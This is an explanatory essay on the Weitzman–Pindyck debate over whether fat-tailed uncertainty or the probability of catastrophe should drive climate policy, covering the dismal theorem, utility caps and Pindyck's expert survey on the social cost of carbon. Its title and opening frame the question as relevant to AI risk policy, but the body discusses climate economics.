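# Should the shape of the tail or the probability of catastrophe drive AI risk policy?

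## What is a fat tail, and why did it matter for climate policy?

Economists and governments use cost-benefit analysis to compare what a policy costs with the harm it would prevent. For ordinary hazards such as road accidents, they have plenty of data because accidents happen often and someone records them. They have no such record for catastrophes, meaning outcomes that cut human welfare severely and irreversibly, up to and including extinction. The probability of a catastrophe is small and uncertain, the harm would be enormous but is also uncertain, and a modest change in how an analyst describes the worst cases can change the result of the analysis.

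Climate economists have argued since the late 2000s over how much the most extreme outcomes should influence policy. Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the probability of extreme outcomes may shrink so slowly as they get worse that they dominate the cost-benefit calculation. Robert Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, replied that policy should depend on how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be and what it would cost to avert. Their disagreement applies to any threat of that size. Weitzman's own list of comparable dangers included runaway computer systems, and the same question now bears on policy towards advanced AI.

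### Distributions and their tails

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every range of values that an uncertain quantity might take. For example, a distribution for the planet's warming by some future date might put a 10 percent chance on warming of 4.5°C or more. The tail is the part of the distribution that covers extreme outcomes, in this case very high temperatures. Economists use "fatness" to describe how slowly the probability shrinks as outcomes get more extreme.

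Pindyck compared two distributions for warming. Under the exponential distribution, the chance of warming above t degrees is e^(−λt), with λ set at 0.5, so each further degree cuts the chance by about 39 percent. Under the Pareto distribution, or power law, the chance is (1 + t)^(−α), with α set at 4/3, so each doubling of 1 + t cuts the chance by about 60 percent. Starting from 3°C, 1 + t doubles at 7°C, but starting from 10°C, it doubles only at 21°C. Pindyck chose the two constants so that both distributions give roughly a 10 percent chance of 4.5°C or more, the upper end of the "likely" range given by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 2007.

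| Warming of at least | Exponential (thin tail) | Pareto (fat tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 22% | 16% |
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 15°C | 0.055% | 2.5% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

The thin-tailed distribution has the higher probability at 3°C, but at 20°C the fat-tailed distribution's probability is almost 400 times as high. A fat tail therefore makes extreme outcomes more likely, but not moderately bad ones.

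It is hard to choose between the two from evidence. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, ran a similar comparison for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He fitted a Pareto distribution and a normal distribution (the bell curve, whose tail is even thinner than the exponential's) so that both gave a 50 percent chance of more than 3°C and a 15 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C was 1.4 percent under the Pareto and seven in ten million under the normal, a ratio of about 20,000. The curves differ greatly only at temperatures where scientists have nothing to measure. Pindyck knew of no data that would allow a test between such distributions.

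Statisticians do not all define a fat tail the same way. In Weitzman's 2009 paper, a tail is fat when the distribution's moment generating function, the average value of e^(sX), is infinite for every positive number s, where X is the uncertain quantity. This happens when the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If it shrinks exponentially or faster, the average is finite for at least some values of s. Pindyck uses the same definition, which counts the lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, as fat-tailed.

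Other authors define the term more strictly. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) reserves "fat-tailed" for distributions that eventually behave like a power law, so the lognormal is only "heavy-tailed". *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the cutoff at the subexponential class, which includes both power laws and the lognormal. *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026) defines this class as distributions for which the chance that two independent draws add up to something huge is about twice the chance that a single draw is huge. These differences matter little for the climate dispute, since everyone agrees that the normal distribution is thin-tailed and the Pareto fat-tailed.

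Some fat tails are also fatter than others. A Pareto distribution has a finite mean only if α is above 1 and a finite variance only if α is above 2. In Pindyck's example α is 4/3, so the mean is finite, at 3°C, but the variance is infinite.

### Putting a value on risk

How much a society should spend on safety depends on more than probabilities, because the same loss hurts more at some income levels than at others. Economists therefore convert consumption into utility, a number representing welfare, and compare policies by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of utility across all possible outcomes.

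The most common formula is constant relative risk aversion, U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η), where C is consumption and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. Pindyck puts the usual range of η at 1.5 to 4, and both he and Weitzman mostly use 2, which reduces the formula to U = −1/C. Suppose a person with consumption of 1 faces a coin toss that may cut it in half. Expected utility is the average of −1 and −2, or −1.5, which is also the utility of a certain consumption of two thirds. The person should therefore be willing to give up as much as a third of consumption to avoid the toss, although the average loss is 25 percent. That third is the willingness to pay, the largest share of income or consumption it would be worth giving up to avoid a risk. This share is the same at every level of consumption, which is why the risk aversion is called "constant relative."

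Marginal utility is the welfare gained from one more unit of consumption. Under the same formula it equals C^(−η), so with η at 2 it is 4 when consumption has fallen to a half, 100 at a tenth, and 10,000 at a hundredth. It grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Cutting emissions today makes later consumption somewhat higher, but how much that is worth depends on how poor people will be then, which nobody knows. Weitzman therefore asked how much present consumption a person would give up for one extra sure unit in the future. Apart from a discount for the delay, that amount is expected marginal utility.

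Where lives are at stake, economists also use the value of a statistical life, the money value that policymakers put on preventing one expected death. They estimate it from choices in which people trade money against small risks. The figure for the United States is roughly $10 million, which means that removing a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is worth $1,000. Weitzman pointed out in 2011 that $10 million was about 200 years of average American income. For his theorem he had used a rounder number, 100 times yearly consumption, and he thought that any such figure, applied to a planetary disaster, could be accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

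### The dismal theorem

Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, a fat tail makes the expected benefit of averting catastrophe unbounded. He called this result the "dismal theorem." Pindyck explains it in two parts, one about statistics and one about welfare.

The statistical part, which Pindyck calls Part 1, starts from a normal distribution for warming with a known mean and a variance that the analyst must estimate from limited data. Uncertainty about the variance is enough to fatten the tail. For example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 puts about one chance in a billion on a value more than 6 above the mean. If the analyst is 90 percent sure that the standard deviation is 1 but allows a 10 percent chance that it is 3, that probability rises to about 0.23 percent, more than two million times as much. Practically all of it comes from the less likely alternative.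 With only two candidates, the tail is still thin in the formal sense, since the wider curve is itself normal. It becomes fat when the analyst cannot rule out any standard deviation, however large.

In Weitzman's model, the uncertain quantity is the logarithm of consumption roughly two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage. The analyst has n observations, which Weitzman interprets loosely as the findings of n studies, and starts with a prior belief that gives each standard deviation s a weight proportional to s^(−k). A larger k represents stronger prior knowledge that the spread is small. Bayes' rule then uses the data to update the beliefs about s. Averaging the normal curves over these updated beliefs produces a Student-t distribution, which looks almost exactly like a bell curve near the middle, but whose density far from the middle falls like a power law with exponent n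 + k. More data raise the exponent and thin the tail, but no finite amount of data restores the normal distribution, because extreme events are so rare that the data contain few or none of them.

Part 2 brings in marginal utility. Pindyck's illustration assumes that consumption equals 1/(1 + T), where T is the warming and 1 is consumption without any warming, so 10°C would destroy 91 percent of consumption. This is far harsher than the usual climate models. With η at 2, marginal utility is (1 + T)², and its average over all possible temperatures is 13 under the exponential distribution. One sure unit of consumption in that uncertain future is therefore worth 13 units in a world without warming, a large but usable number. Under the Pareto distribution, the contributions to the average add up to about 8 by 10°C, 41 by 100°C and 198 by 1,000°C, and the total grows without limit. Warming of 100°C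 or 1,000°C is physically absurd, but in the formula it stands for a loss of 99 or 99.9 percent of consumption. The total is infinite only because of outcomes at least that extreme.

Weitzman later described this as a race in the extreme tail between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damages grow. With a thin tail and damages of the kind Pindyck assumed, probabilities fall fast enough that the worst outcomes add little to expected damages. With a fat tail, they may fall too slowly, and then the expected gain from any policy that limits warming, even slightly, is infinite. Taken literally, this means society should be willing to give up nearly all its output to reduce emissions.

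Whether expected marginal utility is infinite depends on the damage function as well as the tail. In Pindyck's version, it is infinite only if α is no greater than η. A Pareto distribution with α = 4 is still fat-tailed, but with η = 2 it gives an expected marginal utility of just 2. Pindyck's remark that any fat-tailed distribution leads to the dismal conclusion is therefore too strong for his own example. Weitzman assumed instead that each additional degree cuts consumption by the same proportion, which makes marginal utility rise exponentially with temperature. Expected marginal utility is then infinite for any tail that shrinks more slowly than an exponential. Weitzman's definition of a fat tail, one with an infinite moment generating function, fits the theorem because, with constant relative risk aversion, expected marginal utility is the moment generating function of the logarithm of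 consumption.

To keep the numbers finite, Weitzman put a floor under consumption, at a level so low that it amounts to death. He tied the floor to a quantity V, which is like the value of a statistical life but for civilization, or for life on Earth, and is measured in multiples of yearly consumption per person. With η at 2, the floor is 1/(1 + V) of present consumption, or about 1 percent if V is 100 and about 0.1 percent if V is 1,000. Weitzman's theorem is that as V grows, the value of a sure unit of future consumption grows without limit, whatever the finite values of n and k. For any particular V the value is finite, and if V stays fixed while data accumulate, the estimate converges on the correct value. But no one has much idea what V is.

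An example in the 2009 paper shows how much willingness to pay depends on V. Let V be 1,000 and let there be a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. On Weitzman's utility scale, death is 0 and present consumption is worth 1,000, so the risk lowers expected utility to 995. A person would have the same utility with a sixth of present consumption and no risk, so they would be willing to pay about 83 percent of their consumption to remove the risk. If V is 100, the figure is 33 percent. Both results come from one probability and one very large loss, without a fat tail. That is odd for an example meant to illustrate the theorem, and Pindyck based his reply on a similar point.

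The theorem needs several assumptions. Losses must have no known limit, so that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero. People must remain averse to risk, in relative terms, however poor they become. Prior beliefs must put enough weight on very large values of the spread s. Weitzman conceded that a prior that falls faster than any power of s makes the infinite result finite, but added that the result may still be huge and will depend on the prior. Pindyck challenged the assumption that marginal utility can rise without limit. William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that the conditions hold only in a limited set of cases.

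### What Weitzman wanted economists to do

Weitzman criticized the standard practice in climate economics, which relied on integrated assessment models that link economic growth, emissions, temperature and damage. Most of these models treated a central forecast of damage as certain. The few that allowed for uncertainty used thin-tailed distributions or cut the tail off at an arbitrary point. Their damage functions were also mild. In Nordhaus's DICE, the best-known of these models, 10°C of warming reduces world output by 19 percent. Weitzman calculated that if the economy grows by 2 percent a year, this loss would leave people two centuries from now 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to lowering the growth rate to 1.9 percent. In such a model, almost no probability of extreme warming would be high enough to affect the recommended policy. He acknowledged that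 Nordhaus had designed the function for low temperatures and never meant it for such extremes.

His own guess, by contrast, was about a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C within two centuries or so, if countries tightened their policies only gradually. He based it on 22 published studies of climate sensitivity and an allowance for greenhouse gases that warming itself would release. He called the figures wildly uncertain, and that uncertainty was itself his reason for concern. When probabilities are this vague, he argued, the tail is likely to be fat, and an analyst who cuts it off has in effect decided the answer in advance.

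Weitzman therefore advised economists to stop presenting cost-benefit estimates of climate policy as though they were accurate and objective. He argued that simulations that draw thousands of possible futures should include losses of 99 percent of consumption or more before modellers discard the rest of the tail. He thought research money would do more good if spent on studying the worst cases than on refining estimates of the most likely ones, and that some of it should go to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, as an emergency measure. In his view, climate policy was more like buying insurance against a disaster than saving for the future, and he expected the fat tail to matter more than the discount rate, which economists had been arguing about.

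He showed that when damages rise steeply enough, willingness to pay approaches 100 percent of consumption in the limit, but he immediately denied that this was a reason to spend that much on the climate problem. He wrote that he did not know how much caution was warranted and doubted that anyone did, though it was clear to him that emissions should be lower than the standard models recommended. For a sense of scale, he noted that the United States already spent 3 percent of national income on a clean environment. Pindyck read him in much the same way, as warning that ordinary cost-benefit analysis underestimates the gains from abatement. Pindyck thought the warning sensible but disagreed with the theorem behind it.

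Weitzman also had to explain why the theorem should apply to climate change in particular, given the other dangers on his list. His test was the amount of knowledge available, n + k in the model. Astronomers know the orbits of asteroids and the frequency of past collisions, so for asteroids the sum is high and the tail is thin. For genetically modified crops he relied on prior knowledge, since evolution has already tried and rejected countless mutations. Human-caused climate change has no precedent, so its sum is low. He admitted that his ranking of climate above the other threats might be little more than intuition, and he examined only two of those threats, asteroids and crops, in any detail. For runaway computer systems he gave no estimate of either kind of knowledge.

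## What did Pindyck argue?

Pindyck accepted that there are good reasons to think the distribution of climate outcomes has a fat tail. One was Weitzman's statistical argument, and another was that feedbacks in the climate can turn thin-tailed uncertainty about the inputs of a climate model into fat-tailed uncertainty about temperature. He objected to the welfare half of the theorem, which needs marginal utility to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Zero consumption usually means death, so Pindyck agreed that marginal utility should become very large, but he saw no reason to make it infinite. He argued that a utility function with unlimited marginal utility has a fat tail of its own, which matters as much to the result as the fat tail in the probabilities.

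### The model without a cap

He made the point with the same model he used to explain the theorem. In it, T degrees of warming cut consumption to 1/(1 + T), which raises marginal utility to (1 + T)² when η is 2. The economy does not grow, and a future loss counts as much as the same loss today.

Without a cap, expected marginal utility is 13 under Pindyck's exponential distribution (1 + 2/λ + 2/λ², with the rate λ = 1/2) and infinite under his Pareto distribution. To show where the difference comes from, he plotted marginal utility at each temperature multiplied by the probability density at that temperature. Under the exponential, this product peaks at 3°C and then drops towards zero. Under the Pareto, it falls so slowly that its total over all temperatures is infinite.

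### Adding the cap

Pindyck then supposed that marginal utility stops rising once warming reaches some temperature, Tm. Below Tm it is (1 + T)², as before. From Tm upwards it stays at μ(1 + Tm)², where μ is at least 1, so marginal utility jumps at Tm if μ is greater than 1. Consumption keeps falling above Tm, but an extra unit of it no longer becomes more valuable. In Pindyck's example, Tm is 15°C and μ is 2, so at Tm consumption is a sixteenth of its original level and marginal utility is 2 × 16², or 512. He described that number as "shy of infinity, but very large."

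Pindyck suggested several ways to set the cap. It might be the value of a unit of consumption to people whose consumption has fallen to a small fraction of today's level. If a catastrophe killed part of the population, it might be some fraction of the value of a human life, or a multiple of that value to allow for future generations who would never live. He did not derive a number from any of these and left readers to try their own values of Tm and μ.

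Expected marginal utility now has one part for temperatures below the cap and one for temperatures above it:

E(MU) = ∫₀^Tm (1 + T)² f(T) dT + μ(1 + Tm)² × P(T ≥ Tm)

Here f is the probability density of warming and P(T ≥ Tm) is the chance that warming reaches the cap, Tm. When μ = 1, the formula reduces to 13 − (12 + 4Tm)e^(−Tm/2) for the exponential distribution and 3(1 + Tm)^(2/3) − 2 for the Pareto distribution.

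Suppose the cap is at 5°C, where consumption has fallen to a sixth and marginal utility is 36. Under the exponential distribution, temperatures below 5°C contribute 7.4 to expected marginal utility, and the 8.2 percent chance of exceeding 5°C contributes 3.0 (8.2 percent of 36), for a total of 10.4. Under the Pareto, temperatures below 5°C contribute 4.6, and the 9.2 percent chance of exceeding 5°C contributes 3.3, for a total of 7.9. A sure unit of future consumption is therefore worth more under the thin-tailed distribution, although the fat-tailed one has the higher chance of reaching the cap.

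| Cap at | Consumption left at the cap | Exponential, μ = 1 | Pareto, μ = 1 | Exponential, μ = 3 | Pareto, μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| 9°C | 10% | 12.5 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 21.2 |
| 15°C | 6% | 13.0 | 17.0 | 13.2 | 29.7 |

With μ at 1, average marginal utility is higher under the exponential for any cap up to nearly 10°C, and higher under the Pareto for caps above that. The average equals 1, the marginal utility with no warming, plus a contribution from each small step in temperature up to the cap. Each contribution is the rise in marginal utility over that step, multiplied by the chance that warming goes at least that far. That chance is higher under the exponential up to about 4.6°C and higher under the Pareto beyond that, but the Pareto average takes several more degrees to catch up. Above Tm, only the total chance of getting there matters, so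 warming of 20°C counts the same as warming of 200°C.

The multiplier gives that total chance more weight. When Pindyck set it to 3, the range of caps for which the exponential gives the higher figure shrank to between 0 and 6°C. With the cap at 15°C, tripling the maximum barely changes the exponential's figure, because the chance of reaching 15°C is only 0.055 percent. The Pareto's chance is 2.5 percent, and its figure rises from 17.0 to 29.7. Pindyck acknowledged this result and said it was important to find out which distribution is most realistic. He also raised η to 3, which makes marginal utility climb faster. The exponential still gives the higher figure for low caps, but with μ at 1 his formula now puts the crossover at about 7.5°C.

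Pindyck then changed the thin-tailed distribution instead of the cap. When he lowered the exponential's rate from 1/2 to 1/3, its expected marginal utility at a cap of 15°C rose from 13.0 to 24.2, well above the Pareto's 17.0. The exponential now gave a higher expected marginal utility than the Pareto for every cap up to about 26°C. He took this as evidence that the formal shape of the tail is the wrong thing to focus on, since a small change in one parameter of a thin-tailed distribution can matter more than switching to a fat-tailed one.

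The change more than doubles the exponential's chance of warming above 4.5°C, from 10.5 to 22.3 percent. The two distributions now have the same mean, 3°C, but no longer give similar probabilities for the moderately bad outcomes on which Pindyck had matched them. Neither way of matching is obviously right. An analyst who trusts the 10 percent figure for 4.5°C should compare the Pareto with the first exponential, and one who trusts the 3°C average should compare it with the second. Pindyck's example shows that the answer depends on this choice.

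### What he proved and what he assumed

Pindyck's general point is that if marginal utility can never exceed some finite number, its average cannot exceed that number either, whatever the distribution of outcomes. Any finite cap on marginal utility therefore removes the infinity from Weitzman's theorem. The table also has several counterexamples to the claim that fat-tailed risks are always worth more to avoid than thin-tailed ones.

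The crossover temperatures are only illustrative, because they depend on the damage function, η, the multiplier and the calibration. Pindyck said that the basic results would hold in a more complicated model, since the benefit of abatement would still depend on both how likely outcomes are and how they affect consumption and welfare. That is true, but such a model could put the crossover anywhere.

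Whether there should be a cap, and how high, is a matter of judgement. Weitzman had kept his numbers finite by putting a floor under consumption, which in Pindyck's model has the same effect as a cap when μ is 1. Weitzman's floor of about 1 percent of present consumption corresponds to a V of 100 and a Tm of 100°C. With that floor, the Pareto distribution gives a value of 63 and the exponential still gives 13. The two economists agreed that the value is finite but differed on whether the limit is low enough for an analyst to stop worrying about the tail. Pindyck's examples use much lower caps than the one implied by Weitzman's floor.

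Expected marginal utility also differs from the value of climate policy. Pindyck wrote that the uncapped Pareto distribution implies a willingness to pay 100 percent of GDP to limit warming by even a small amount. But expected marginal utility measures the value of one more unit of consumption that arrives however hot the planet gets, and in his model a policy that lowers the temperature adds less consumption the hotter the planet is. When the planet has warmed by 100°C, one degree less of warming adds only about 0.0001 to consumption. Marginal utility there is about 10,000, so the gain is worth about 1. One degree less is worth the same at any other temperature, because with η at 2 utility is −(1 + T).

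Expected utility therefore depends only on average warming, which is 2°C under the exponential and 3°C under the Pareto. Without any cap, a person would give up two thirds of consumption to remove the exponential's warming and three quarters to remove the Pareto's. The fat tail raises willingness to pay, but it stays well below 100 percent. With η at 3, utility falls with the square of 1 + T, the Pareto's average loss becomes infinite, and the dismal conclusion returns. Pindyck was right that a thin-tailed distribution can justify a great deal of spending, but his figures for expected marginal utility don't reliably show how much.

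### The case for insurance

Weitzman had compared strict climate policy to buying insurance against a disaster. Pindyck agreed that the case for such a policy would have to rest on that argument. He thought the most likely course of warming, damage and abatement costs could not justify an immediate policy much stricter than the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions. His conditions for buying the insurance do not include a fat tail. They are a significant probability of catastrophe, which can be small, a large benefit from averting it or reducing its impact, and a cost low enough to be worth paying.

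Pindyck also argued that if there is a significant probability of warming above 10°C, and people agree that such warming would be catastrophic, then society should act quickly, and that it does not need a complicated analysis or a debate about utility functions to reach that conclusion. He stated the general principle that if we face a "near-existential and not totally improbable threat" and can do something to avert or at least reduce it, then we should.

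A rough calculation shows that even a small probability of catastrophe can justify a policy to prevent it. Warming of 10°C destroys 91 percent of consumption in Pindyck's model. With η at 2, a policy that costs 2 percent of consumption and removes the risk entirely is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is more than about 0.2 percent. This is the break-even probability, at which the policy's expected benefit equals its cost. If the policy only halves the risk, the break-even probability is about 0.4 percent. The chance of warming above 10°C is 0.67 percent under the exponential distribution and 4.1 percent under the Pareto, so the policy is worth its cost under either distribution.

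The utility function does matter, however, for how much to spend. Willingness to pay to remove a 1 percent chance of losing 91 percent of consumption is about 4.5 percent of consumption if η is 1.5, 9 percent if it is 2 and 59 percent if it is 4. Pindyck regards all these values of η as reasonable. His principle therefore supports doing something, but it does not determine whether that should be a modest carbon tax or a complete rebuilding of the energy system.

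This argument also relies on the phrase "not totally improbable," and Pindyck admitted that the probability is hard to determine. He asked whether the chance of warming above 10°C was below 1 percent or above 4 percent, and he conceded that for someone concerned only with such extremes, a fat tail implies a much stronger policy response. But he argued that when policy takes all possible outcomes into account, what matters is how it shifts the whole distribution. Once there is a cap, nobody can tell in advance whether a fat-tailed or a thin-tailed distribution will support the stricter policy. He added that the world also faces other catastrophes, and spending on those leaves less money for this one.

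Pindyck was not arguing for doing nothing. He wrote that the possibility of an extreme outcome was central to the design of climate policy, and that economists should estimate the probabilities as well as they could, with an emphasis on the extremes. Weitzman wanted much the same research.

### A test with three distributions

The 2010 model was only an illustration. In *The Climate Policy Dilemma*, Pindyck (2012) used a more realistic setting to ask again whether the choice between a thin and a fat tail changes what society should be willing to pay. He compared three distributions for warming by 2100, all calibrated to a mean of 3°C and a standard deviation of 2.1°C. The first was a thin-tailed gamma distribution, fitted to the 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the IPCC reviewed in 2007. The second was a Frechet distribution, which is moderately fat-tailed. The third came from a simple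 model of climate feedbacks by the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker. Its tail is so fat that even its mean is infinite, so Pindyck calibrated it only over temperatures up to 50°C.

For each distribution, Pindyck calculated the share of consumption that society should be willing to give up, now and in the future, to keep warming in 2100 at or below 3°C. The thin-tailed gamma distribution gave the highest willingness to pay, and the very fat-tailed Roe-Baker distribution gave a very low one. If two distributions have the same standard deviation, the one with more probability at extreme temperatures must have less somewhere else. Here the fat-tailed distributions had more probability between 1°C and 4°C and less between 5°C and 8°C, and he attributed the result to the lower probability of those moderately high temperatures.

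Pindyck's result also depends on his mild damage function. He assumed that 4°C of warming in 2100 would cost 3 percent of that year's GDP, by slowing economic growth a little each year. This implies that 20°C of warming would cost only about 14 percent. Because losses are this small even at 20°C, the far tail has little effect on the result, whatever its shape. The test shows that fat tails do not always imply a high willingness to pay, but a critic like Weitzman would say that the assumptions about damage had already ruled out catastrophe.

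When Pindyck doubled the damage, willingness to pay roughly doubled. Under the gamma distribution it came close to 10 percent of GDP, but only with η near 1 and no discounting of future welfare. Discounting welfare at 1 or 2 percent a year reduced it sharply. In an earlier calculation of the same kind, published in *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (2012), he found that willingness to pay was generally below 2 percent unless he made extreme assumptions. These results depend on discounting, which the 2010 model left out. If future welfare is discounted at 2 percent a year, a loss a century from now gets only about a seventh of the weight of the same loss today, and the break-even probability rises accordingly.

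Pindyck concluded that neither integrated assessment models nor calculations like his own could justify a strict policy. The case for one would have to rest on the possibility of a catastrophe, and the models contained no information about that. He suggested approaching the problem the way analysts had approached nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They had no data from which to estimate its probability and no reliable model, so they considered events that could plausibly happen, and their analyses still helped governments judge the benefits of arms control. For climate, economists could list a few catastrophic outcomes, agree on probabilities that a range of economists and climate scientists would accept, and calculate what it would be worth to avert them. If that value was large under most reasonable assumptions about risk aversion and discounting, it would support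 a strict policy.

### Asking experts for the probabilities

In 2016 Pindyck tried to collect such probabilities to estimate the social cost of carbon, the monetary harm from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide, without an integrated assessment model. *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck 2018) describes a survey that asked experts how likely various economic losses were, but not what would cause them. A loss of a fifth of world GDP does the same harm whether it comes from extreme warming with moderate effects or from moderate warming with extreme effects.

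Pindyck looked for experts by searching a database of academic publications for work on climate change from the previous ten years. From about 50,000 results, he kept the most-cited tenth in each of five research areas, such as economics and geology, and found email addresses for 6,833 of the authors. About 1,000 responded. He discarded incomplete and nonsensical answers, and then those with the most extreme estimates, leaving 534 responses.

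Each respondent gave the probability that climate change would reduce world GDP in 50 years' time by at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent if countries took no further steps to cut emissions. Respondents also estimated how fast emissions would grow without new policies and how fast they could grow without causing a GDP loss of 20 percent or more. They gave the discount rate they thought should be used, and rated their confidence in their answers from 1 to 5.

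Pindyck treated a GDP loss of 20 percent or more as the catastrophe to avoid, a much milder event than the 91 percent loss in his 2010 example. For comparison, he told respondents that American GDP fell by 25 percent in the Great Depression. To estimate the social cost of carbon, he took the present value of the GDP that the world would save by eliminating the possibility of such a loss, and divided it by the discounted emissions cuts needed to do so.

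Pindyck worked through a hypothetical expert's answers to show the method. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a 20 percent loss, a 4 percent chance of a 50 percent loss, and otherwise a loss of 10 percent or less. The expected loss is about 5 percent of GDP, or about 2.3 percent without the two worst outcomes. Suppose also that avoiding those two outcomes requires emissions to shrink by 2 percent a year instead of growing by 2 percent. At a 4 percent discount rate, the benefit is then worth $89 trillion and the cuts come to 1.1 trillion tons, which gives a cost of carbon of about $81 a ton. The discount rate matters less here than in most estimates, because a higher rate reduces both the benefits and the tons. When Pindyck raised it from 2.5 to 6 percent, the result fell only from $121 to $65. In a variation on the same example, the cost of carbon fell from $124 to $55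 if the expert saw no chance of the two worst outcomes.

To turn the real answers into a cost, he fitted three distributions to them: the thin-tailed gamma, the fat-tailed Frechet and the lognormal, which he treated as intermediate. Under all three, the chance of losing 20 percent or more of GDP was about 26 percent. That is much higher than the small probability his insurance argument depended on, and it explains why most of his estimates were well above the roughly $40 a ton the US government was then using.

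| Respondents (number) | Gamma (thin tail) | Lognormal | Frechet (fat tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (534) | $209 | $278 | $295 |
| Economists (157) | $149 | $262 | $348 |
| Climate scientists (307) | $200 | $260 | $270 |
| Confidence of 3 or more (230) | $108 | $135 | $138 |
| Confidence of 3 or more, with more extreme answers removed (212) | $67 | $84 | $86 |

Thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions fitted the answers about equally well. For all respondents together, the fat tail raised the estimated cost of carbon by about 40 percent. Restricting the sample to the more confident respondents had a larger effect, cutting the estimate roughly in half. Among economists, however, the fat tail more than doubled the estimate. The survey could not show which shape is right, because its questions covered no losses above 50 percent, where the distributions differ most.

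Two features of the calculation also kept the tail from having much effect. Pindyck stopped counting at a loss of 99 percent of GDP, and he added up dollars of lost GDP without allowing for risk aversion. A 50 percent loss therefore counted two and a half times as much as a 20 percent loss, whereas in his 2010 model it would have counted four times as much. These choices made the calculation simpler and easier to defend, but it answers a different question from the dismal theorem, which depends mostly on consumption becoming more valuable as people become poorer.

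Pindyck acknowledged weaknesses in the survey. Only about 9 percent of the people he contacted gave usable answers, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply, or may have exaggerated to influence policy. Some climate scientists may not have known what GDP includes, and some respondents may have forgotten that countries already had policies to cut emissions. Because a probability cannot be below zero, errors in small probabilities tend to push the average up. Other problems, such as ignoring damage that does not show up in markets, could have pushed the estimates down, and he could not say whether the net bias was upward or downward. He would have preferred interviews, so that an analyst could check that each expert understood the questions, but his budget and his promise of confidentiality ruled them out.

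For these reasons he declined to recommend a single number. He suggested about $80 a ton for someone who gives more weight to economists and to confident respondents and removes the outliers, and about $200 for someone who treats all respondents equally.

The spread between experts is the most important result for his wider argument. Respondents largely agreed about how fast emissions would grow and how much they would have to fall, but they disagreed about the probabilities of large losses. Their estimates of the cost of carbon, all calculated at the same 3 percent discount rate, ran from almost nothing to more than $1,000 a ton. His approach replaces an argument about the tail of a distribution with a question about how likely a catastrophe is, and the people he considered best qualified to answer it disagreed widely.

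In *What We Know and Don't Know About Climate Change*, Pindyck (2023) still argued that policy should depend on the chance of a catastrophic outcome, and that uncertainty is no reason to delay action. Later estimates of the cost of carbon are at least as high as his and vary at least as widely. Frances Moore of the University of California, Davis, and her co-authors surveyed experts, who thought the published estimates were too low, and then used a statistical model to adjust those estimates to match the experts' views. The adjusted distribution has a mean of $284 a ton for emissions in 2020, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $32 to $874.

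## When does the shape of the tail still matter?

Pindyck wanted policy to depend on how likely a catastrophe is, whether or not the tail is fat. But if nobody has observed the catastrophe, an analyst may have to estimate its probability from a distribution fitted to milder outcomes, and that estimate depends partly on the shape of the tail.

His own two distributions show how large the effect can be. He matched them at 4.5°C, and they diverge quickly above that. The table applies his model, with η at 2, to four definitions of a climate catastrophe. It treats any warming beyond the threshold as no worse than warming at the threshold. The last two columns show the share of consumption a person would give up to eliminate the risk.

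| Catastrophe means warming of at least | Consumption lost | Probability, exponential | Probability, Pareto | Willingness to pay, exponential | Willingness to pay, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 82% | 10.5% | 10.3% | 32% | 32% |
| 6°C | 86% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 23% | 31% |
| 10°C | 91% | 0.67% | 4.1% | 6% | 29% |
| 20°C | 95% | 0.0045% | 1.7% | 0.09% | 26% |

If the threshold is 10°C, a policy that costs 2 percent of consumption is worthwhile under either distribution, but one that costs 10 percent is worthwhile only under the Pareto. If the threshold is 20°C, even the 2 percent policy isn't worthwhile under the exponential. Pindyck had conceded that the shape of the tail matters to anyone who cares only about the extremes.

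He could still answer that the parameters matter as much as the shape. When he lowered the exponential's rate from 1/2 to 1/3, its chance of 10°C or more rose to 3.6 percent, close to the Pareto's 4.1 percent. But this answer is weaker at higher temperatures, because the Pareto's chance of 20°C or more is about 14 times the new exponential's 0.13 percent.

The shape of the tail also matters less when the threshold is closer to the middle of the distribution. Weitzman calculated the chance of 5°C or more of warming at different concentrations of greenhouse gases, using a Pareto and a normal distribution for climate sensitivity. At 400 parts per million, where the median forecast is 1.5°C, the chance is 1.5 percent under the Pareto and about one in a million under the normal. At 900 parts per million, the median is 5.1°C, so 5°C is no longer in the tail, and the chance is 52 percent under the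 Pareto and 51 percent under the normal.

Weitzman argued that a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because wrongly assuming a thin tail would do more harm than wrongly assuming a fat one. Averaging Pindyck's two distributions gives a 0.87 percent chance of warming of 20°C or more, which is half the Pareto's figure and about 190 times the exponential's. Someone who only suspects that the tail is fat should therefore act much more like someone who is sure of it than like someone who is sure it is thin.

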